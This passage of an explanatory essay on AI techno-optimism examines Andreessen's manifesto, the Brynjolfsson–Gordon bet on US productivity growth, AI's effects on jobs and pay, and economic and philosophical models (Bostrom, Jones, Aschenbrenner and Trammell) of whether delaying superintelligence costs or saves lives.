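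Andreessen makes the same accusation against his opponents in the June essay, where he calls the fear of AI a "millenarian apocalypse cult". Such a group expects a sudden transformation of the world and thinks only the faithful can bring it about or survive it. That description would fit many believers in a technocapital singularity just as well.

Neither accusation shows that anyone is wrong, because a belief can give people comfort, a community and a set of heroes and still be true. The comparison is more useful for asking whether believers would change their minds if the facts went against them. Andreessen's claim about innovators' profits passes this test because economists could correct it, but his claim that technology can solve every material problem does not, because he can answer any failure by asking for more technology. He demanded a testable hypothesis from people who fear AI,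 and he should have held this part of his own argument to the same standard.

### The investor's interest

Andreessen stands to gain if governments do not regulate AI. TIME reports that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Disconnect describes the June essay as part of the technology industry's habit of using misleading visions of the future to make money.

Andreessen's financial interest doesn't refute his argument. The quality of Nordhaus's estimate doesn't depend on who quotes it, and anyone can check the history of electric light. Andreessen may also have invested in AI because he already believed in it. His interest matters more when readers have to take his word, as when he says that AI will soon bring great benefits, or that nobody has proposed a harmful use that isn't already illegal. Readers should remember that his firm would profit if they believed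 these claims. They should also look for what he leaves out, as they would with a drug company's summary of its own trials.

Andreessen can't fairly complain about this, because he does the same to others. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the venture capital firm Point Nine, objects that he attacks the motives of worried people and barely discusses their worries. Point Nine also invests in technology, so a person's investments do not determine what they think about AI.

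### What they have said since

Verdon now talks less about the will of the universe and more about culture. The investor Lonsdale, who interviewed him, presents e/acc as a response to people who spread distrust of technology, and hopes it will inspire a renaissance in the West. Verdon has also applied thermodynamics to computer hardware. In October 2025 Extropic presented a prototype chip that uses random electrical noise to calculate. The company estimated that such chips could run a simple image-generating model with about 10,000 times less energy than ordinary processors. That estimate came largely from simulations, and the same reduction may not hold for larger models.

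Andreessen has not withdrawn the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted an October 2023 conversation in which he defends it (*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*). He has, however, become a little more modest about how fast AI will change things. In 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he still expected AI to transform education (*Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, Conversations with Tyler). But in April 2026 he argued that utopians and doomers both overestimate the speed of change (*Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, a16z).

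That is very different from the "intelligence takeoff" he described in 2023, and it weakens his claim about delay. If hospitals, schools and companies take many years to adopt AI, then slowing its development by a few months may cause fewer deaths than he implied, because the technology would have gone unused during those months anyway.

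## The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet on productivity growth

Most of Andreessen's forecasts about AI and prosperity have no date, but two American economists have bet on a narrower claim with one. Erik Brynjolfsson, of Stanford University, expects productivity to grow much faster in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s, largely because of AI. Robert Gordon, of Northwestern University, doubts it. Their bet is closer to a forecast of AI's benefits than Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is, because average incomes can't keep rising for decades unless people produce more per hour.

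### The terms

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that "Private Nonfarm business productivity growth will average over 1.8 percent per year" in the United States from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. This wording appears in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors and business partners. The two men registered the bet on Long Bets, the site that also hosts Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives the stakes as $400. Each man presumably put up $200, since Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that both sides must stake the same amount, at least $200 each. The money goes to charity, and Brynjolfsson calls the wager "more of a reputational bet".

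Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to rise by more than 60%, to 1.8%, for Brynjolfsson to win. But Brynjolfsson could win even with growth slightly below the average since 1947, which is 2.1% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

### Two kinds of productivity

The bet is about labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures, counts the hours of employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. Its main quarterly series excludes farms, government, non-profit organisations and households, and covers about 76% of the American economy.

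Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment. If a baker buys a second oven, she may bake more loaves an hour without having learned anything new about baking. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given combination of labour, equipment and materials. The two are roughly related by

growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.

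Suppose capital per hour grows by 3% a year and capital earns a third of all income. The extra equipment then accounts for one percentage point of labour productivity growth. If labour productivity grows by 2%, the other point comes from TFP growth. Companies' heavy spending on computers for AI can therefore help Brynjolfsson win even if nobody has become better at using the equipment.

### Gordon's case

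Gordon thinks the inventions made between about 1870 and 1970, such as electric power, running water and the internal combustion engine, changed life far more than anything since. Many of those gains could happen only once. A family that gets a tap stops carrying water for good, and no later improvement to the tap will save as much work. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps are minor compared with having "trucks instead of horses".

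Computers raised productivity growth to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarise Gordon's explanation that companies received a one-time gain from installing computers. A related view is that good ideas still exist but are getting harder to develop.

In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) predicted that labour productivity in the whole economy would grow by 1.3% a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007. He expected output per person to grow by 0.9% a year, less than half its average rate between 1891 and 2007, and the real income of the bottom 99% to grow by only 0.4%. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) attributed only half of the slowdown in economic growth after 2006 to productivity, so he could lose this bet and still be right that the economy will grow slowly.

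In the 2010s, Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee were already arguing that rapid change was about to begin. Bloomberg View's *With the dot-com revolution of 1994-2004 long dead* called them techno-optimists and objected that chips had been improving more slowly than Moore's law since 2005. Productivity growth stayed low for the rest of the decade, which favored Gordon's side.

But people can gain running water only once, and that doesn't show that nothing as useful will follow it. To conclude that, Gordon has to forecast inventions that nobody has made yet. His argument about AI is more specific and easier to check. He doubts that AI can automate a large enough share of tasks to make much difference to the whole economy.

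### Brynjolfsson's case and the J-curve

Brynjolfsson regards AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in nearly every industry and leads to further inventions. Such technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity, and he estimates that electricity took about thirty years. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. They gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

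Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this delay affects the statistics and called the pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains that companies have to train workers and redesign their operations before a general-purpose technology is much use to them (Syverson 2026). This work is an investment, but statisticians rarely count the result as output.

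A hypothetical company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. It asks ten of them to redesign the business around AI, so output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, and measured productivity falls by 10%. The statistics don't count the redesign as output, though they would have counted a new office built by the same ten people. Once the redesign is finished, all 100 employees return to making goods and produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22% in a year, although the true improvement was smaller and some of the work behind it took place earlier.

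Measured TFP has a second distortion. The new way of organising the company is a kind of capital, but statisticians don't count it as an input, so they attribute the output it produces to greater efficiency. They therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

The J-curve makes slow growth hard to interpret. If companies adopt AI widely and productivity barely changes, Brynjolfsson can say that they are still investing, while Gordon can say that AI isn't very useful. Syverson adds that with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade. To his credit, Brynjolfsson has accepted a deadline, but he could be right about the J-curve and still lose if the gains don't arrive until 2032. He expects AI to take effect faster than electricity did because people can use it without special equipment or skills.

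### The score after 27 quarters

In figures that the Bureau published on 5 November 2026, productivity had grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the fourth quarter of 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is 27 of the bet's 40 quarters, if the first quarter of 2020 counts as a quarter of growth. Ten years at 1.8% would raise productivity by 19.5%, and it had already risen by about 15.8%. The growth needed over the remaining three and a quarter years is

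(1.018^10 / 1.022^6.75)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 1.0% a year.

Brynjolfsson has a comfortable lead. Even if productivity grew by 1.1% a year for the rest of the decade, which is Gordon's figure for the 2010s, the ten-year average would be about 1.84% and Brynjolfsson would narrowly win.

Gordon still has a chance, because productivity grew by less than 1% a year for several years in the early 2010s. Revisions could also help him. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimate of the hours Americans worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. A revision of the same size in the other direction would raise the growth Brynjolfsson needs from 1.0% to 1.4% a year. Single quarters are a poor guide, since annualised growth in the first three quarters of 2026 was 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%. On Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business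 productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, fourteen forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance in an undated reading, which seems low given the latest figures.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". His co-author Rock thinks the AI reflected in the statistics is mostly the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is too new to have had much effect.

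Syverson is more cautious, although he helped to develop the J-curve. He ignores most of the jump and fall in productivity during the pandemic, which he thinks came largely from changes in who was working. If restaurants close and software companies stay open, average output per hour goes up without anyone becoming more productive. Productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022, but that acceleration began when investment in AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates. He thinks AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration.

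Syverson also compared industries. If AI were responsible, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use it most, such as information and finance, and least in those that use it little, such as mining and construction. He found a positive correlation, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, since its productivity accelerated a lot with little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong. Syverson warns that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern is risky, and with so few industries to compare, the correlation is at most a hint that AI raised productivity growth.

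So Brynjolfsson may win the bet even if he was wrong about AI, because its terms don't cover what causes productivity growth. The bet on metals likewise had no terms about why prices fell.

### Why forecasts of AI's effect differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from a standard approximation, that the gain in TFP equals the share of tasks a technology improves multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of each by about 14%. Multiplying these gives

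0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. He thought even this was probably too high, because the early experiments had tested easy tasks.

Goldman Sachs has forecast that generative AI could raise American labour productivity by 15% over ten years once companies have widely adopted it. A TFP gain of perhaps 9% would be enough to produce that increase, since companies invest more when they become more efficient. In Acemoglu's formula, a 9% gain would require AI to cut costs by 36% on a quarter of all tasks. He assumed that AI would affect far fewer tasks and save much less on each.

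Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early AI systems. In Brynjolfsson's own study of customer service, agents who used a language model became about 14% more productive on average, and the most improved group gained 34%. AI systems have since become far more capable, so they probably affect more tasks, and save more on each, than Acemoglu assumed. His low estimate of adoption has been more accurate. In March 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that only about 6% of American companies were using generative AI, and its economist Joseph Briggs called the effect on the whole economy "quite negligible". Adoption has sped up since then.

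Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were installing it. A dynamo, or electric generator, leads to many other inventions, and a microscope makes research more productive, so both can raise growth for much longer. *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) argues that language models will increase the rate of innovation as well as help workers with existing tasks. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out the effect on innovation.

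A single decade of data won't show whether AI gives productivity a one-off gain or permanently faster growth. A one-off gain of 15% spread over ten years adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade, the same as a permanent rise of that size. After thirty years, the one-off gain would still leave productivity 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, while the permanent rise would leave it about 50% higher.

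| Forecast or precedent | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Current growth, if it continues | About 0.7 points a year above the 2010s |
| Earlier general-purpose technologies, according to Syverson | 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity 15% higher over ten years |
| The highest claims Syverson mentions | 5 to 10 points a year for a few years |

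Some people expect even faster growth. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll arranged a bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the fast-growth side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%. Output per person must be at least 15% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not count. American output per person last grew that fast during the Second World War.

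The odds reflect the participants' beliefs imperfectly, because winnings are worth less to someone who is about to become much richer anyway. A person who expected explosive growth might therefore want better odds than the probability alone would justify. Moll (2026) partly deals with this by having the parties adjust payments for inflation and by sending any money MacAskill wins to charities that work on AI safety and similar risks. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the participants rely on each other's reputations.

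### More code, but not many more products

A large gain on one task can have a small effect on the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The rest of the work on a project can explain much of the first gap. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed to release a program, and AI lets programmers write 2.8 times as much code an hour. Coding then takes 12% of the original time, but planning, testing and review still take 67%. The team finishes in 79% of the original time and can release about 27% more programs. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 50% more.

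The lack of downloads is a bigger problem for optimists. People have only so much use for new apps, and a program that nobody downloads adds little to anyone's standard of living. But downloads are an incomplete measure, because a company can benefit from software it writes for its own staff.

Profits show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this under the J-curve while companies are investing, but Gordon would also expect it if the technology were disappointing. Profits can also understate the benefits, since competition may lead companies to pass the savings on to customers.

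### Jobs and pay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen predicted that AI could bring record growth in jobs and wages. Syverson explains why employment need not fall when productivity rises. Higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so people buy more. A company whose workers become twice as productive needs 25% fewer of them if it sells 50% more, but it has to hire if its sales more than double. Workers who lose their jobs may also find new ones in industries where productivity has grown more slowly. The economy had time to make these changes with past technologies, but Syverson doubts that it could keep up if productivity growth rose by 5 to 10 percentage points.

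So far, he finds, AI has had very little effect on total employment in either direction. Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, the optimist in the bet, updated the "Canaries" study with Chandar and Chen in August 2026. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap could mean that companies are using AI to do work they once gave to beginners, although other changes in those industries may also have affected young people in exposed jobs.

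The wider labour market shows neither Andreessen's boom nor a collapse. Layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million in September 2026, and employers hired 5.4 million people. Nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter, while hours worked grew 0.1%.

Workers have received only part of the recent gains. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1%, while hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices rose by 1.0%. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Brynjolfsson could therefore win the bet even if most workers see little improvement, as they did for decades in early industrial Britain.

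### Optimistic about technology, pessimistic about its use

In November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, the writer James Pethokoukis asked him what made him confident that America would avoid another fifty years of disappointing growth. Andreessen replied, "Well, we probably will have another 50 years". He added that if he was wrong, it might be because a new generation of founders and engineers did not share the beliefs of the one before. In *How social media is saving the AI revolution*, Pethokoukis blames the long slowdown on opposition from the media, environmental activists and left-wing politicians, and sees the same opposition in campaigns against data centres.

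This is consistent with Königs's definition of techno-optimism, since someone can think that people should welcome a technology and still expect them to reject it. Andreessen had described how this could happen in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, an essay from March 2023. He argued that regulation keeps technology out of health care, education and housing, so these sectors become more expensive while other goods get cheaper, and they take up a growing share of the economy.

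The effect on growth can be large. Suppose productivity rises by 4% a year in industries open to new technology and not at all in the others. If the open industries make up 60% of the economy, overall growth is 2.4%. If falling prices then shrink their share to 40%, growth drops to 1.6%, even though the technology is improving as fast as before. On these numbers, Brynjolfsson would go from winning the bet to losing it.

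But an optimist who argues this way can credit technology for fast growth and blame its opponents for slow growth. His claim would be testable if he predicted larger gains where there are few rules. Software is a good test because programmers don't need a permit to release an app. They have taken up AI very quickly, but releases have risen only modestly and downloads haven't risen to match, which is hard to blame on regulators.

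## Calculations of what delaying AI would cost

Andreessen claims that slowing AI leads to deaths. Several philosophers and economists have tried to quantify this by comparing the deaths a delay would cause with the deaths it might prevent.

### A break-even sum

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose AI would prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths, and a one-year delay would cut the chance of human extinction by *d*. The delay costs 60 million × *f* lives and saves an average of 8 billion × *d*. It saves more lives than it costs if

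*d* > 0.75% × *f*.

If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.075 points, or about one chance in 1,300, is enough.

Counting life-years instead of lives gives less weight to the death of a 90-year-old than to the death of a child. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, but most people who die in a given year are old and would not have lived that much longer. If AI gave each person it saved another 15 years, the break-even cut would fall to 0.75% × 15/40 × *f*, or about 0.28% × *f*, which makes delay easier to justify. But if AI also stopped ageing, people who died during the delay would lose the same very long lives as people who died in an extinction, and the break-even cut would return to 0.75% × *f*.

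The sum leaves out future generations and any other disasters during the delay that AI could have helped prevent. It also takes *d* as given, although *d* depends on what people do with the extra year. It is zero if safety researchers learn nothing, and negative if a more careless developer catches up.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10^13 stars that includes our galaxy. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, each second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers around the stars ran simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

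Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the calculation looks like an overwhelming argument for acceleration. His reason is that a delay loses only a small part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts *T* years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of *t* years is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than *t*/*T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if *T* is only one billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion.

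Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to "Minimize existential risk!" This doesn't necessarily mean delaying AI, because a delay could increase the total risk, for example by leaving people without AI's help against an engineered pandemic. Nobody can measure effects as small as one in a billion, or even be sure whether they are good or bad.

Many people also doubt that failing to create someone is a loss in the way a death is. Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, on which only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. He thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from settling space, and cited the poor record of technology forecasts as a reason not to rule it out. Those people would have to survive until the technology arrived, so on this view speed matters as well as safety.

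### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones left out both space settlement and future generations. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. A planner chooses how many years to use AI. According to Markus Academy (2023), which summarises one of his lectures, the planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility, or well-being, that people get from what they consume:

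*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*).

Here *T* is the number of years of use, *δ* is the extinction risk per year of use, and *c* is consumption, which grows while AI is in use. In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth raises utility by more than about 1%.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Suppose people today value an extra year of life at six times their yearly consumption. The best choices are then:

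| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists commonly use values of *γ* between 1 and 3, so reasonable people could accept anything from a one-in-three chance of extinction to almost no chance. When *γ* is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise utility by only a sixth, which would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven. This is a serious problem for optimists whose argument depends on AI making everyone rich.

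Longer lives are a stronger argument than higher consumption for taking risks with AI. Jones found that people should tolerate much more extinction risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Extra consumption adds less to people's lives the more they already have, but another healthy year is worth roughly as much as a year lost to extinction.

In Jones's basic model, waiting does not make AI safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model so that the economy can also grow without AI and a pause can reduce the risk. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that produced some of the results. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

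People can also spend money on safety without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a later paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. The amount could be very large, because American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, cutting everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth over $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

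### When faster growth lowers the risk

In Jones's model, the risk ends as soon as the planner stops using AI. But if people already have dangerous technologies, they remain at risk even if they stop developing new ones. With a constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a thousand years, and would almost certainly die out eventually. To survive indefinitely, people have to reach a stage where the yearly risk falls towards zero.

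Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster technological progress might help. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, both economists, add up the risk over time:

chance of surviving = *e*^(−sum of each year's risk).

Faster progress means people spend less time at each level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a 0.2% risk each year. The total risk is about 18% if people take a century to pass through it, and about 9.5% if they move twice as fast.

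Richer people are also willing to give up more for safety. In Jones's example with *γ* equal to 2, people value a year of life at 6 times their yearly consumption now, and at 13 times once their consumption has doubled. They would therefore spend a larger share of their income on avoiding extinction. Julian Simon similarly argued that people want cleaner air as they become richer. If the same is true of existential risk, it will rise for a time and then fall. In a 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner called the present a possible "time of perils", in which people can destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. He accepted that in some versions of his model, nothing people did could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

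Speed does not help if the danger comes from the act of inventing something. Suppose building the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, has a one-off 10% chance of killing everyone. Building it sooner would not lower that chance, and would leave less time to make the system safe.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) limit their claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technologies together. The claim does not cover a government that speeds up AI while vaccines and AI safety research continue at their old pace. An accelerationist could reply that AI will speed up every other field, but the safety technologies would have to arrive before the dangers they protect against.

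Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Up to that rate, faster progress can make people both richer and safer, but beyond it they have to choose between the two. This is a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but it doesn't show that the fastest possible rate is best.

Another objection, from a participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that countries that fear being conquered will spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. The United States, for example, was the world's richest large country when it built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

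### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting view and asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die immediately in surgery but will die of the disease without it. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

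Bostrom supposes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, doctors might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

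or when *x* is below 97%. By this measure Königs's technology with a 20% chance of causing extinction is an excellent bet. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want to slow AI down would like to build it later, when it is safer, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, while safety research lowers the risk of disaster at a rate *r*. They should wait until the risk has fallen to

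(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

and launch immediately if it is already lower. These are some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

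If research removes 10% of the risk each year, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year. Very slow research makes waiting pointless unless the risk is very high, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary.

Many of these delays are too short, because Bostrom's death rate is too high. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which fits a life expectancy of 40 years only if people are equally likely to die at every age. At that rate 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the total from his own figure of 170,000 a day. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years rather than months.

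Other assumptions make less difference in ordinary cases. With a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each successive year, and drops to 6.7 years if, in addition, life after superintelligence is twice as good.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom also expects safety research to go faster once a superintelligent system is ready to launch, because researchers can test the system itself. In his main scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, and 5% or 10% for the five years after that. His resulting advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly, then pause before using it widely.

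In one scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends exactly when research slows to 5% a year. Many of the other pauses also end when one of his phases does. Because the phases are guesses, the pause lengths are too. The general case for a late pause is stronger, but it depends on developers being able to keep a finished and possibly dangerous system under control while they study it.

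Bostrom also finds that people should often shorten the years before the system is ready, if they can. With five years to go and a starting risk of 20%, they should launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would, even after a pause. This is why Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent.

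### Whose lives count

Most criticism in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns the person-affecting view. Several readers object that people care about their descendants and humanity's survival as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the view as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a reasonable position. He also thinks that governments in practice care even less about future people than about those now alive.

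Even a little concern for future generations changes the results. One reader adjusted the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With that change and Bostrom's original death rate, the best delay rises from 8 months to almost 11 years if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The longer delay lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

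People alive now also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so she can wait for a safer system. An 80-year-old American will probably be dead by then. Bostrom thinks that prioritising the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But average life expectancy doesn't show how deaths are distributed. One critic points out that the average is the same whether 97% of people are certain to die and the rest live 1,400 years, or there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. Most people would think it monstrous to choose the first option.

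Other readers doubt that death is the worst outcome. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in servitude for centuries, and longer lives would make that worse. There may also be safer ways to live longer. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer delay, and calculates its effect, but he doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is without superintelligence. Kurzweil's failed forecasts are a reason not to count on one soon, but also a reason to doubt that AI would quickly deliver 1,400-year lives.

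### The same formula with different inputs

Bostrom's waiting formula also works for people who disagree with him about whose lives count. They only need to change *m*₀ to the share of whatever they care about that a year's delay would lose. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, does this for humanity as a whole, by comparing the danger of launching AI with the danger of some other existential catastrophe during the wait. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year:

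| What a year's delay costs | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.75% of people now alive (roughly the actual rate) | 6% | 11 years |
| A 0.1% chance of another existential catastrophe | 0.9% | 29 years |
| One-billionth of humanity's future | About 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

Safety research probably would not keep removing a tenth of the risk for 160 years, so there is little reason to take the last figure literally. But someone could agree with Bostrom about the facts of AI and still want to wait decades longer.

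People who agree about whose lives count can still disagree about how much safer a delay would make AI. With the actual death rate and a starting risk of 20%, people should launch immediately if research removes 1% of the risk each year, but wait a little over four years if it removes half. An optimist who says that safety research needs advanced systems to work on and a critic who says that it only needs time are disagreeing about how quickly research would reduce the risk during a delay.

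The size and timing of the benefits matter too. Someone who thinks AI will prevent a tenth of deaths should accept a delay in exchange for a tenth of the reduction in risk that Bostrom would require. Slow adoption by hospitals would make a short delay even less harmful. Andreessen's conclusion follows if the risk is zero, because a delay then doesn't improve safety. If the risk is 99% and research can't reduce it, it is best never to launch, even in Bostrom's simplest model.

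### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Nobody knows whether the risk of extinction from superintelligence is closer to 1% or 50%, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it. A formula cannot make up for that, and its precise answers may give readers false confidence. Binder calls any estimate of the best risk to accept "very speculative", and Bostrom advises readers of his paper not to fixate on the specific numbers. One reader on LessWrong complains that the delays in Bostrom's paper range from nothing to nearly a thousand years. There is also good reason to doubt such calculations because experts were badly wrong when they made forecasts about AI and mathematics only three years ahead, on questions with clear answers.

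But people have to decide how fast to develop AI whether or not they use numbers. A government that rejects a one-year delay because it wants to save lives is assuming that the delay would cut the risk of extinction by less than 0.75% × *f*. The break-even calculation makes that assumption explicit, so people can judge whether it is plausible. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, Andreessen has to believe that no use of an extra year could lower the chance of extinction by even one in 1,300, which is a very confident claim about something nobody can measure.

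People who want a long delay need equally strong assumptions to justify it with this calculation. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a twenty-year pause would have to cut the risk by about 15 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% can't justify the pause on those grounds, even if it removed the risk entirely, and would have to appeal to future generations. A rough range for each input can therefore rule out some positions, though it leaves many others open.

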